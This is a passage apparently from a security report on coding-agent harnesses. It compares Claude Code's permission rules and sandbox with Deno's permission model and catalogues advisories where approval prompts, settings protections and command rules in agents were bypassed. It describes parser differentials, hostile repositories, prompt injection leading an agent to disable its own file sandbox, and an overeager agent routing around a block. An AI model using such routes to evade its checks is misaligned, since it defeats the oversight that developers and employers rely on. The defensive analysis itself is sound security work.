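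The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to shell commands and everything they start, so a script that avoids the harness rule still fails in the sandbox. But Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, and by default a sandboxed command may read almost the entire computer, so somebody has to list the secrets file as off limits. The University of Vermont says the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. It also points out that users can widen access, because Claude Code combines the exceptions from every settings file and an exception overrides a block. An employer can prevent this by accepting only its own exceptions. The sandbox must also keep commands away from the settings files that define its limits.

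If the secret is kept somewhere other than the laptop, nothing on the laptop has to enforce the rule. The agent may still need the database to run its tests, so something must give it limited access without revealing the password. A credential proxy, like the one in Anthropic's cloud sessions, is one way to do this.

### Borrowed authority

Even an unaltered check can let an agent misuse access that it legitimately has. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a protected system folder, so the operators gave it permission to write to that folder. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write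 to the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Nobody had tampered with anything, and the operating system had applied its rule correctly. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The operators had permitted it to write statistics and the user had permitted it to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission it was using.

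A coding agent has a similar problem. The developer supplies the authority, but a stranger's bug report may supply the target. If the agent then asks to upload a file, the tool call names the tool and its inputs but does not record whether the developer or the bug report prompted the upload. A saved rule that allows the upload applies in both cases. The agent also adds a risk that Hardy's compiler did not have, because a model may treat any sentence it reads as an instruction, while the compiler treated a file name only as a file name.

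Tymshare first gave programs a way to declare which authority they were using. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file already included fourteen logical operators. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability both identifies one object and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would write to the file it identified. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give the compiler for that file.

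The nearest equivalent for a coding agent is a credential for a single repository in place of the developer's full login. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from a security company, also recommends capabilities for AI agents. Capabilities limit what an attacker can do through a fooled agent, though the agent remains just as easy to fool.

### Ways to supply the guarantee

The main remedies put the check, or the thing it protects, out of reach of the account that runs the agent.

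An employer can keep the rules in a system folder that only an administrator can change. In the notation above, *P*(*u*, *f*) then no longer includes "write", so neither the agent's commands nor a developer without administrator rights can edit the rules. Anthropic gives these managed settings priority over the developer's own, and an employer can also set Claude Code to ignore permission rules from any other source.

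A developer who is an administrator can still edit the file, so some employers use device-management software to reinstall it on a schedule. The settings also apply only to Claude Code, so the developer can switch to another tool. Protecting the rules doesn't let the harness check anything more, either. And if an administrator mistakenly blocks Claude Code from reading the file, and no other managed policy is present, sessions start without those rules.

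Another option is a separate user account. Microsoft treats the separation between users as a security boundary, so it promises to fix flaws that let one user reach another's data. If the agent has its own account, with access to the project folder and little else, it can't reach the developer's other files even if the harness fails. But if the harness and its commands both run under the new account, they again share a row in the matrix, and the commands can still tamper with the harness. Protecting the check requires one account for the harness and another for the commands. Both setups take effort because the developer's logins, tools and file permissions don't carry over automatically.

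Remote execution moves the work to a different machine. The virtual machine in one of Anthropic's hosted sessions never receives the developer's GitHub login and contains no personal files. According to Anthropic, a proxy outside the machine also blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch. A command might still defeat a harness that runs beside it in the virtual machine, but it would gain much less. However, the employer has to trust the vendor with more, including the source code and a stored GitHub credential. The employer can host the sessions on its own servers instead, but it is then responsible for isolating them.

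A server that holds the data can also check permissions itself, and this comes closest to meeting Anderson's first two conditions. No program on a laptop can change GitHub's rules by editing a local file, and every push to the shared repository must go through GitHub. In hosted sessions, GitHub's branch rules determine which branches the agent can update. But GitHub applies those rules to the access the developer connected, and Anthropic warns that a rule this access can bypass won't stop the agent either. This is Hardy's problem again, since the agent's request arrives with the developer's authority. Giving the agent a narrower credential helps here too.

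The last remedy is to remove a tool rather than check how the agent uses it. Anderson accepted that a check inside an application could be secure even on an ordinary commercial computer, if users had only the application's query functions and could not write programs with them. The people who built and maintained the system still had to be trustworthy. An agent that can search and read project files but has no shell is close to that case.

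Removing only some of an agent's tools restricts it less than it seems to. Anthropic points out that limiting the web-fetching tool does not cut off the network while the agent still has a shell. An agent with no shell can still edit a build script, and its code will run when the developer later runs that script. If the agent loses its editing tools too, it can only explain code and suggest changes, and most people who install a coding agent want more than that.

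### What a check is worth without the guarantee

Microsoft has faced the same question with User Account Control (UAC), introduced in Windows Vista, which includes a dialog that asks for consent before a program receives administrator rights. In a 2007 post, Microsoft stated that UAC was not a security boundary. When an administrator approves the dialog, the program gains rights but still runs in the same account as that person's other programs, so an ordinary program can alter files that the privileged one later loads. Microsoft chose this design for convenience and accepted that a way around the dialog, however easy, would not count as a security bug. It still lists UAC among the features it does not commit to fixing through security updates.

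Microsoft introduced the dialog anyway because it wanted people to stop using administrator rights all the time and software companies to write programs that didn't need them. The company considered the barrier, even with its gaps, "better than no sandbox at all". A reader commented on the post that weak security is far worse than none because it creates a false sense of security.

That objection is serious, but its force depends on whether people take more risks because the prompts are there. Prompts help a developer who would have kept production passwords on a laptop anyway. But if the developer keeps them there only because the agent "always asks first", they may well be worse off than with no prompts and no passwords on the laptop.

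Imperfect checks are easier to defend for coding agents than they were for UAC, because most of the real harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue involved no attacker. A prompt that a malicious program could evade will usually still appear when an agent makes a mistake, because the mistake is not an attempt to evade the harness. Checks also make attacks harder. An injected instruction has to produce a request that passes the rules, and a failed attempt may appear as a strange prompt.

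This defence has limits. An overeager agent may look for another route when something blocks it, and find a gap in a rule without any hostile intent. Attackers also have more reason to make the effort as a product spreads. Microsoft had recommended a similar restriction on Windows XP even though malicious programs could escape it, because so few people used it that malware authors hadn't bothered to write the code. Microsoft expected that to change once Vista made the technique common. The Nx attack showed that attackers are already interested in coding agents.

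Vendors of coding agents promise more than Microsoft did for UAC, because they commit to fixing a harness that skips a required approval. Their security advisories describe many such failures. The commitment covers faults in the approval check but not what a command does after the user approves it.

Microsoft later built a replacement for UAC, a Windows 11 feature called Administrator protection, which runs approved programs under a hidden, separate account that Windows generates. Microsoft describes this as a new security boundary and commits to fixing any security bugs reported in it. A researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding software vulnerabilities, found nine ways to bypass the feature and silently gain full administrator rights. Microsoft fixed all nine, some before the official release, although its policy for UAC would not have required a security update for any of them.

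## A comparable design: how Deno's permissions work and where they stop

Deno runs programs written in JavaScript or TypeScript. Like a coding agent's harness, it runs under the user's own account, keeps a list of what the code may do, and prompts the user at the terminal when the list doesn't cover a request. But Deno checks the running code each time it tries to open a file or contact a server, whereas Claude Code checks a command only once, before it starts. Deno's track record therefore gives a good idea of how much protection a permission system can provide without help from the operating system.

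Ryan Dahl created Node.js, the most popular program for running JavaScript outside a browser, and in 2020 released Deno as what Theobald (2026), in *Secure by Default?*, calls a second attempt. By default, every package that a Node.js program loads can do whatever the user's account can do. Deno instead gives code no access to files, the network, other programs or environment variables until the user grants it, according to its official guide, *Security and permissions*. Environment variables are named settings that a program inherits when it starts, and they often include access keys.

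### What a user can grant

Access falls into eight categories. Each has a flag, an option that the user adds to the command that starts the program.

| Flag | What it opens | A narrower form |
|---|---|---|
| `--allow-read` | Reading files | `--allow-read=./data` |
| `--allow-write` | Writing files | `--allow-write=./tmp` |
| `--allow-net` | Network connections | `--allow-net=example.com:443` |
| `--allow-env` | Environment variables | `--allow-env=API_KEY` |
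| `--allow-sys` | Facts about the machine, such as its memory | `--allow-sys=osRelease` |
| `--allow-run` | Starting other programs | `--allow-run=git` |
| `--allow-ffi` | Loading native libraries (compiled code from languages such as C) | `--allow-ffi=./libfoo.so` |
| `--allow-import` | Importing code from further web hosts | `--allow-import=example.com` |

A flag without a value usually grants access to its whole category, so `--allow-net` alone permits connections to every server. A host listed without a port number covers all of that host's ports, according to OpenReplay's *Deno Permissions Model Explained*, but it covers subdomains only if the user adds a wildcard. The short flag `-A` grants all permissions, which gives the program the same access it would have in Node.js.

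Every allow flag has a matching deny flag, which overrides it where the two overlap. A user can allow all reading but exclude one folder of secrets. Deny rules in Claude Code also override allow rules.

If the code requests access that no flag covers, and the program is running in a terminal, Deno pauses and shows a prompt. The user can allow this one request, refuse it, or allow the whole category. When there is no terminal, or the user has added `--no-prompt`, the request fails. Requests covered by a deny flag also fail without a prompt.

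AlHamdan and Staicu (2025), in *Welcome to Jurassic Park*, a peer-reviewed study of Deno's security, point out that Deno does not save a user's answers to permission prompts for the next run. Permissions therefore don't pile up from one session to the next, as they do when a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again". But the user must answer the same questions every time or write out a long list of flags. Package authors mostly recommended broad permissions instead. The study examined 5,400 packages from deno.land, Deno's main package registry, as of November 2022. Of these, 1,123 documented the permissions they needed, but only 53 named specific files, hosts or programs, and 33 told users to grant every permission.

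Since version 2.5, a Deno project can store named permission sets in its configuration file. According to OpenReplay, a developer can define a set that lets the program read and write only the `data` folder, then start the program with that set's name. The sets go into version control with the rest of the project, so colleagues can review them. The same release added a log of every permission the program requests, whether or not Deno grants it, which helps a developer find the narrowest set that works.

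A program can also check whether it has a permission with `query`, prompt the user for one with `request`, and give one up with `revoke`. Deno's guide gives the example of a program that reads its settings at startup and then revokes its own read access. After that, any further read needs a new prompt, or fails if prompts are off. Revoking access matters because all the code on one thread has the same permissions. A package that only formats dates can read every file the main program can, unless the program has revoked that access or moved the package into a worker, a separate thread that can have fewer permissions.

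Finally, an organisation can hand the decisions to a permission broker, a separate program that receives every permission request and replies "allow" or "deny". Deno then ignores its permission flags and shows no prompts. If the connection fails or a reply is malformed, Deno ends the program immediately. Running the broker under an account that the developer's programs cannot alter would protect the policy but not its enforcement, because Deno's own process still has to send each request and carry out the answer, and the user turns the broker on with an environment variable.

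### One file read, step by step

JavaScript has no built-in way to open a file. Deno runs JavaScript in V8, the engine from Google's Chrome browser. V8 can add numbers and call functions, but Deno has to supply any function that accesses something outside the engine, such as a file. In Deno, those functions call native code written in Rust, and that code checks permissions.

Suppose a user starts a program with `--allow-read=./data`, and the program tries to read `./data/prices.csv`. V8 passes the call and the file path to Deno's Rust code, which checks the path against the deny flags and then against the grants. The grant for the `data` folder covers the file, so the Rust code opens the file through the operating system and returns its contents to the program.

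Now the program tries to read `./keys.txt`, which no flag covers. The Rust code shows a prompt, or raises an error if it can't show one. The program can catch that error and carry on without the file. Deno asks the operating system to open the file only if the user agrees. The operating system would open it even without that agreement, because Deno runs under the user's account, which has permission to read the file.

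The access matrix from the security theory makes the gain precise. There, *P*(*u*, *o*) was the set of ways in which the account *u* may use an object *o*. Let *G*(*o*) be the uses that allow flags and prompt answers grant, and *D*(*o*) the uses that deny flags forbid. If the checks work, JavaScript code *j* inside Deno has

*P*(*j*, *o*) = *P*(*u*, *o*) ∩ (*G*(*o*) ∖ *D*(*o*))

Code running in Deno gets fewer permissions than the user account that runs it. A command that an agent harness starts has all of the account's permissions, *P*(*u*, *o*), unless a sandbox restricts them.

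Two of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor are that it checks every access and that nobody can tamper with it. Deno's *Security Policy* lists both as aims. All access to files and the network "must always be guarded by a runtime permission", and because all JavaScript counts as untrusted, the permission check is never written in JavaScript, where the code it restricts might alter it. The policy also treats V8 as a secure sandbox. AlHamdan and Staicu consider that assumption reasonable, since every web browser that runs strangers' code depends on a similar one. The assumption can still fail, though. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Deno package*, a list of Deno's published vulnerabilities, includes a 2023 memory error that let code read or write outside its allotted memory. Only one version of Deno had the flaw, and GitLab considers it unlikely that anyone exploited it.

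Deno deliberately exempts one kind of access from its permission check. Before the program starts, Deno loads all the modules it can identify without running any code, and it doesn't check permissions for these loads. Once a module runs, its requests are checked like any others. Researchers still used this exemption as one of their main lines of attack.

### Programs and libraries outside the check

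A program that Deno starts under `--allow-run` is an ordinary process. It doesn't run inside V8, so it can make its own requests to the operating system without going through Deno's Rust code. For such a program *c*,

*P*(*c*, *o*) = *P*(*u*, *o*)

and the flags that restricted the JavaScript have no effect on it. Deno's reference guide states that granting `--allow-run` "essentially invalidates the Deno security sandbox". The worst case is permission to run Deno itself, since the code can then start a second copy with every permission.

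Limiting the flag to one program offers only partial protection because the limit covers the program's name but not its arguments. OpenReplay gives the example of `cat`, a harmless utility that prints files. Code with permission to run `cat` can read any file the user can.

Native libraries loaded under `--allow-ffi` bypass Deno's permission checks in a different way. They run as machine code inside Deno's own process and can make system calls directly. Deno's guide advises users to treat both permissions as equivalent to `--allow-all` when deciding whether to trust a program.

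The guide also warns that two permissions that look reasonable alone can be dangerous together. If code may run a trusted program and also write to the folder that contains it, the code can replace that program, and the next run will execute the replacement with all of the user's rights. Coding agents routinely have both permissions, because their purpose is to edit files in a project and then run what the project contains.

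Many Deno packages contain code that starts other programs. AlHamdan and Staicu searched the source code and found functions that need permission to do this in 532 of the 5,400 packages. When they included all the packages' dependencies, the number rose to 2,713. This is an upper estimate, since a package may never use the part of a dependency that starts a program.

For code the user doesn't trust at all, Deno recommends four measures together:

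- grant the fewest permissions possible, and fix in advance which modules may load;
- put the untrusted part in a worker with fewer permissions than the main program;
- add the operating system's own restrictions;
- run everything in a virtual machine or a similar isolated environment.

Half of that list is outside Deno. Its developers are open about this, although earlier versions of the documentation made bolder claims. AlHamdan and Staicu quote a promise that users could run untrusted code "with confidence" and would no longer need to audit their dependencies.

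### What the critics found

AlHamdan and Staicu tested that promise and found what they call *shadow permissions*, which are permissions that implicitly grant others without telling the user. On many systems, a program that may write to any file can change a script that the user's computer will later run outside Deno, so unlimited write access usually amounts to full access. Unlimited read access is less serious, but it also exposes environment variables and system information on Linux, which makes them available as files. A user who refuses `--allow-env` but grants `--allow-read` could therefore still expose the same keys.

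They also found a leak through the loading exception. Code with file permissions but no network permission could put data in the address of an imported module, and Deno would send it out on a later run. The Deno team at first defended unchecked loading as part of the design but later agreed to restrict it. OSV (2025), a public vulnerability database, records that the new `--allow-import` flag fixed the problem. Deno now imports code only from a short list of well-known hosts unless the user adds others.

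The team's response to a third finding was more mixed. A folder can contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location on the disk. If a user downloads a stranger's project and grants access to one of its folders, a link in that folder may lead to the rest of the computer. The company that handled the disclosure rated this as high severity. Yet according to Deno's current reference guide, the check still applies to the link's location, and a program may read through the link to a file outside the permitted folder. Deno does now require full access for links into sensitive system folders on Linux, and unrestricted read and write permission for code to create new links.

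Communication was part of the trouble. AlHamdan and Staicu first reported their findings in early 2023, and the exchange was friendly until the developers stopped answering. They made more progress after bringing in the disclosure company at the end of that year.

The 2026 blog post *I'm not a fan of Deno's security model* criticizes the permission prompts. They appear in the same terminal that the restricted code uses, and the code needs no permission to print there or to read what the user types. It may therefore be able to disguise the question, or collect an answer before the user has seen the question. The post compares this with typing a password into a web page while an attacker's code is running on it. By contrast, `sudo`, the standard command for gaining administrator rights on Linux and macOS, asks for the password before it starts the other program.

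Deno's developers have blocked several of these tricks. GitLab describes one from 2023, in which a multithreaded program could overwrite the prompt after it appeared, so that the user seemed to be confirming something unrelated. But in 2026 the developers closed a report about hiding a prompt with terminal colours. According to the post, they replied that the prompt stayed partly visible and that changing the colours was legitimate, since AI agents often do it. The critic argues that no list of fixes can be complete, because many terminals have their own special codes.

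A harness is less exposed to this problem than Deno because it normally captures a command's output and passes it to the model instead of letting the command write directly to the screen. This removes the easiest way to fake a prompt, though the text inside a genuine prompt still comes from the model.

The critic next objects to `--allow-run` with a program's name, such as `git`. The system searches a list of folders for a program with that name, and the code that starts the program could influence the search. That code could also set environment variables that made the system load extra code into the permitted program. The developers closed this second route by making Deno require unlimited `--allow-run` before code may set those variables. But many ordinary programs, especially text editors, have settings that make them run other commands. The critic concludes that permission to run a single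 command is mostly not useful unless somebody has prepared that command and its surroundings for hostile users.

All of these objections arise because the operating system doesn't restrict Deno's process, so if one of Deno's checks is missing or wrong, nothing else stops the code. When the critic raised this, one of Deno's developers replied that the permissions mainly protect against "malicious code that isn't smart enough". A great deal of malicious code isn't smart, and an attacker who wrote a package for Node.js may never have considered Deno. But this is a much weaker promise than being able to run untrusted code with confidence.

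### A company that relied on it

MacWright (2026), in *I was a fan of Deno's security model*, responds to the post from experience. MacWright spent most of four years at Val Town, a service that runs its users' JavaScript on its own servers. The company had used a sandbox library for Node.js, found it inadequate, and moved to Deno. MacWright reports that Deno's flags caused no security problems in that time.

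This is the best evidence in Deno's favour, since strangers could submit any code they liked. But it comes from one company, and it would not include an escape that nobody noticed. Val Town also turned prompts off from the first day, never granted `--allow-run`, and gave the code an artificial set of environment variables. Those choices rule out most of the attacks in the critical post. Its author concedes that Deno may be safe under similar conditions but still advises against it. Val Town and the author disagree less about the facts than about whether people will keep to such a strict setup.

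MacWright also disagrees about the purpose of the prompts, seeing them mainly as a way for developers to discover which permissions a program needs and write them into the configuration, rather than to approve requests one by one as the program runs. A coding agent's manual mode depends on one-by-one approval, and it has no final configuration to work towards because each task needs different commands.

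The critic would instead put the whole process in a sandbox that Linux enforces. MacWright discussed this option constantly with colleagues at Val Town, but most hosting companies already run their customers' programs inside containers (isolated packages of software), without the rights needed to set up further isolation. The company could have rented entire machines, but that would have meant much more maintenance. Deno worked everywhere, including on the developers' Macs, which explains why a competent team might choose its permission system even though it is weaker than a Linux sandbox.

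### The record of advisories

Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for Deno in cargo* lists 26 advisories and rates two as critical, 14 as high and ten as moderate. Four of the high-severity advisories concern the permission prompt; three describe ways to fake it and one describes a way to bypass it. Other databases have different criteria for what to include, and AKAOMA's *deno CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists 38 entries up to October 2026. Totals like these are a weak measure of how secure a program is, because they depend on how hard people have looked for vulnerabilities.

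GitLab's list has 23 entries from 2021 to 2026, not counting one duplicate. About 15 of them concern a permission check or prompt that failed. Most of the rest are crashes, encryption faults, and similar bugs that any large program might have.

Many of the permission failures happen because Deno checks a name, but the operating system then opens whatever the name refers to. On a Mac, an accented letter can be encoded in two ways, and the file system treats file names that differ only in this encoding as the same. Deno compared names byte by byte, so a deny rule for one encoding didn't cover the other. Similarly, its network functions compared a server's name with the deny rules but didn't check the IP address behind it, which the user might have forbidden.

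These examples mostly involve deny rules because an unfamiliar spelling of a blocked folder's name gets through when everything else is allowed. When the user has allowed only one folder, an unfamiliar spelling is refused, which is annoying but safe. Deny rules in coding agents have the same weakness, and Anthropic warns that they cover only the usual form of a command.

Other failures come from functions that lack a necessary permission check. Node.js has far more packages than Deno, so Deno's developers added functions that imitate those of Node.js. Each gave programs another way to reach a file or a server, and so needed its own check. According to GitLab, Deno's version of Node.js's web functions made requests without checking for network permission, a flaw that versions before 1.34.0 did not have. In 2026, a function that loads environment variables from a file turned out to need only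 permission to read that file, although it changed variables the program had no permission to change.

Anderson's point about size applies here, because Node.js compatibility made Deno bigger every year. Dahl has also complained about the pressure to be compatible, though for other reasons. *Deno is joining Cloudflare* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a comment in which Dahl says that the "gravity well of node compatibility" forced Deno to behave exactly as Node.js does.

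Deno's developers accept that a way around a permission is a bug, and they usually fix it, which protects users who update. But starting a program under `--allow-run` doesn't exploit a bug, so no update will restrain that program.

### Node.js and Java

Node.js now has a permission model too. Willison dates its first version to April 2023 and its promotion to a stable feature to January 2025. Users have to turn it on, and as of October 2026 they could allow or block all network access but not access to particular hosts. The Node.js documentation compares the model to a seat belt. It is meant to stop trusted code from accidentally touching the wrong files, and it offers no guarantee against malicious code, which can get around it. Deno's developer gave a similar reply, but the Node.js warning is in the documentation, where users can read it before they decide what to run.

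Java had a much older system, the Security Manager, which dates from the 1990s and was designed for applets, small programs that web pages ran on a visitor's computer. Unlike Deno, it could give one library fewer rights than the rest of the same program, because each check examined the whole chain of calls that had led to the request. Java's maintainers marked it for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in March 2025. They explained that applets had disappeared, that few server programs had ever used the feature, and that maintaining it across Java's large library took a lot of work. They recommended containers and operating system controls to people who still needed isolation.

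On 9 October 2026 Deno announced that its whole team was joining the internet company Cloudflare. The team will publish fixes for another year and then stop developing Deno, though others may continue because the code is open. Security was not the reason. Dahl wrote that "marginal performance or UX or security benefits are not enough" to justify reimplementing Node.js. Java's maintainers had reached a similar judgement about their own feature. Checks inside a language runtime take a lot of work to keep complete, and most programmers don't value them enough to justify that work.

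### The difference a shell makes

Deno can restrict programs, though with gaps, because JavaScript can reach the outside world only through functions that Deno supplies. Similarly, a coding agent's model can act only through the harness's tools. If those tools could only read and edit files in the project, the harness would control the model's access to the outside world as Deno's Rust code controls JavaScript's.

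The shell tool changes that, because the harness can't monitor what a command does once it is running. In Deno's terms, the agent has `--allow-run` for a shell. Deno's guide specifically advises against granting a sandboxed program that permission, and groups it with full access.

A harness can be more selective than Deno because it checks the full text of a command, not only the program's name. A Claude Code rule can permit `git commit` and refuse `git push`, whereas `--allow-run=git` permits both. A person or a second model can also read the command and judge whether it fits the task. But the text may not show what the command will do when it runs. For example, `npm test` doesn't show what the tests will do.

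An agent could gain Deno's advantage if its shell were replaced with a tool that runs only JavaScript, inside Deno, with access only to the project folder. That would suit an agent that analyses data or calls a few web services, but a coding agent also needs compilers, test runners and version control, which are separate programs that Deno can start only with `--allow-run`. To restrict those programs too, the limits must apply to every process that a command starts. The operating-system sandbox described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* does this for shell commands, but Deno's permissions can't.

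### Code that models write

People use Deno's products to run code from language models. In its announcement of the Deno Sandbox service, Deno says that many customers of Deno Deploy, its hosting business, had started building platforms where a user asks a model for a program and the program runs immediately, without anyone reviewing it. These programs often call a model too, so they need network access and a secret key that somebody else pays for.

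Deno's developers offered these customers Deno Sandbox, rather than the runtime's flags, as the main defence. It runs each program in its own small Linux virtual machine, which starts in under a second and lasts at most 30 minutes. A shell command or a native library is no longer a special danger to the host, because everything the program starts stays inside the virtual machine.

As in Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the secret key out of the machine. Here it adds the key only to requests to hosts the customer has approved. The program is given a placeholder, so an attacker who tricks the program into sending it elsewhere does not get the key. The proxy can also block every host not on a list. A misled program could still run up the customer's bill by making wasteful requests to the approved service.

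Deno still suggests that customers who run JavaScript add the `--allow-net` permission flag inside the virtual machine as a second layer. The team has also published *clawpatrol*, an open-source project it describes as a security firewall for agents. Deno Sandbox runs on Deno Deploy, which Deno plans to close six months after the October announcement, so Sandbox customers will need another way to isolate their code by April 2027.

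## Security advisories: where prompts and command rules have failed

Most of Deno's permission flaws came from a missing check or from a check on a name that could refer to something else. Coding agents have built up a similar record of flaws in less time, documented mainly in security advisories. An advisory describes a flaw, the versions it affects and usually the fix. Most have a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

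### Counts by class and product

Plaskett's review lists flaws that the makers of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex had fixed by May 2026. The table counts its entries.

| Class of flaw | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs before the user trusts the folder | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| An action runs without the required prompt | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| The agent can overwrite protected settings files | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
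| Requests go to unapproved network addresses | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A web link opens the agent with unsafe input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A command escapes the sandbox | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 10 | 2 | 29 |

These counts are minimums. Plaskett left out plugins and MCP servers (separate programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard, the Model Context Protocol). The zero for Cursor in the second row is also too low, because CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54131* records a flaw, fixed in Cursor 1.3, that let an attacker bypass the user's allowlist and run commands without a prompt.

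The totals are a poor way to rank the products. Both Codex entries link to changes in its public source code rather than to advisories. Codex also sandboxes commands by default, so fewer of them depend on a prompt. Plaskett notes that a flaw in one agent often turns up in another because the vendors made similar design choices.

### Code that runs before the user agrees

Claude Code shows a trust dialog when a user opens a folder they haven't already trusted. According to CVELogic, versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 checked for existing trust using a file inside the repository, which Claude Code didn't validate. A hostile repository could therefore make itself appear to be part of a project the user trusted. Claude Code would then skip the dialog and immediately run the repository's hooks.

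Other flaws involve Git, a version-control program. Git's settings can name programs for it to run, and a harness may trigger them when it calls Git in the background to see which files have changed. VulnCheck's *Mistral Vibe < 2.23.3 Arbitrary Command Execution via git fsmonitor Hook* describes such a flaw in Mistral's coding agent. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws of this type in seven agents, four of them still unpatched when the article appeared in September.

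Some products ran code specified by a project without asking the user first. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, Amazon's Q extension for VS Code started the MCP servers listed in a project as soon as the user opened the folder. The servers inherited the user's whole environment, which for many developers includes cloud credentials. Mindgard's *Mistral Vibe CLI Python Tools Code Execution* describes a similar fault in Vibe, which ran certain Python files from the project every time it started.

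Vendors don't always record such flaws as vulnerabilities. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Cursor fixed one flaw in three days and then closed the report as "informative".

### Actions that skip a required prompt

The largest class in Plaskett's review concerns commands that should have caused a prompt but didn't. Most of the Claude Code cases involve its built-in list of read-only commands, which run without a prompt. An attacker who can make a "read-only" command write a file or start a program therefore avoids the prompt. For instance, OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) records a parsing error that let one text-editing command write to any file the user could change.

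Other agents could take actions the user had not approved. Vulners' *CVE-2026-56074* describes PraxionAI, an agent framework that stored approvals by tool name and ignored the inputs, so approving one harmless shell command approved every later shell command. In OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, the command checked for approval could differ from the one that ran, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26325* (2026). Kiro CLI, Amazon's terminal agent, did not check where the input to its approval prompt came from, so text fed into the program could get tools to run without the user's approval, according to GCVE's *GHSA-CV6R-HX5V-C4M6* (2026).

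These three are ordinary programming mistakes, and careful engineering can remove them. The faults in judging shell commands have proved much harder to eliminate.

### Settings, addresses and misleading prompts

All five settings-file flaws in Plaskett's review affect Cursor. The harness had a list of protected files, but an attacker could refer to the same file in a way that didn't match the list. At least two arose because Windows lets a program write the same path in several ways. Deno had the same problem with accented letters on the Mac. In the agents Plaskett examined, hooks load only at startup, so a planted hook wouldn't normally run until the next session.

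An agent can also be allowed to change its own limits. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that text from an attacker could get agents running on DeepSeek's harness to turn off their file sandbox without the user's approval. DeepSeek has since released fixed versions.

The network flaws come from approving entire sites, even though a reputable site can host hostile pages. From version 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, Claude Code's web-fetching tool treated every page on the model-hosting site huggingface.co as approved in advance, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*. Anyone can publish there, so the approval covered pages an attacker controlled. Plaskett notes that Cursor's default list of trusted hosts includes GitHub, which also carries material from strangers.

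Vendors do accept misleading prompts as vulnerabilities, though Plaskett's review doesn't list them separately. GitLab reproduces an advisory in which Anthropic admitted that Claude Code's trust dialog had not properly explained that "yes" let the tool execute files in the folder without asking again. Anthropic rewrote the warning. Adversa AI, a security company, complains that version 2.1 made the dialog less informative. It says that an earlier dialog warned about a project's MCP servers and offered to continue without them, but the new one asks a general safety question that doesn't mention them.

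A prompt can also be accurate but incomplete. Claude Code's dynamic workflows are JavaScript programs that the model writes and the harness runs without an operating-system sandbox. The approval dialog is the only defence, and Plaskett worries that a user who doesn't view the raw script may approve commands without knowing what they do.

### Why a command's text is not enough

Most of the failures with shell commands happen because the harness checks the text of a command, but what the command does depends on the shell and the program the shell starts.

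A command's effect depends on both its text and the state of the machine when it runs, including files, settings and the replies of any servers. A permission rule depends only on the text. If the same command is harmless in one state and harmful in another, a rule that allows it allows the harm, and a rule that denies it also blocks the harmless use. Better pattern matching can't help, because the text is identical in both cases.

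For example, the saved rule for `npm test` still matches after the command has been changed to run a different program instead of the test suite. The command is defined in the project file `package.json`, which the agent may edit, perhaps for a good reason or perhaps because of a sentence in a hostile bug report. In manual mode the developer would see a prompt for the edit, but it would look like any other change to the project. In the modes that accept edits automatically, no prompt would appear for the edit or the command. The harness has followed its rules throughout, so the vendor has no bug to fix.

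Checkmarx's *CVE-2025-58374* describes a flaw in Roo Code, an open-source agent that runs inside code editors. The agent's default list of commands for automatic approval included `npm install`, which installs a project's packages and also runs scripts that the project defines. If a user had turned on automatic approval, opening a hostile project could be enough for its code to run. Version 3.26.0 fixed the flaw.

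An attack can also change state that isn't stored in a file. Docker describes one, discovered by the security company Pillar, that changed an environment variable Git uses to decide how to display its output. When an ordinary Git command was run later, Git ran the attacker's program instead of displaying the output normally. Pillar found that the attack worked in Cursor even when the user's allowlist was empty. In *The Agent Security Paradox*, danusminimus describes reporting a similar flaw in August 2025, learning in September that Cursor considered it a "systemic issue", and seeing a fix in January 2026.

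### Parser differentials

Even when a command's text determines what will happen, the harness may misinterpret it. A parser is the part of a program that breaks text into meaningful units, such as a command and its inputs. A parser differential occurs when two parsers interpret the same text differently.

Let *H*(*t*) be the set of commands that the harness finds in the text *t*, and *B*(*t*) the set that the shell actually runs. The check is complete only if

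*B*(*t*) ⊆ *H*(*t*)

so that every command the shell runs is one the harness has examined. If the shell finds a command that the harness missed, that command runs unchecked.

VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* describes a flaw in how Roo Code handled comments in shell commands, which the shell ignores. Roo Code and the shell identified the start of a comment differently, so the shell executed text that Roo Code had treated as a comment. Plaskett describes a flaw in Codex, whose harness translated commands for PowerShell, a Windows shell, into a simpler form before checking them. The translation mishandled one special marker, so a command that looked like a harmless query could write a file. OpenAI responded by making Codex treat commands with that marker as unsupported.

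Claude Code shows a permission prompt when it can't fully parse a command, but this helps only if the harness detects that parsing failed. In a parser differential, parsing succeeds but gives the wrong result, so this prompt doesn't appear.

The sure way to remove the parser differential is to use a single parser, so that the harness passes the shell only the commands it has already separated and approved. Shells make that difficult because they fill in variables, wildcards and the output of other commands while the command runs. Even a perfect parser would not show what `npm test` will do, because that command runs a script defined in the project's own files.

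### Why the lists stay incomplete

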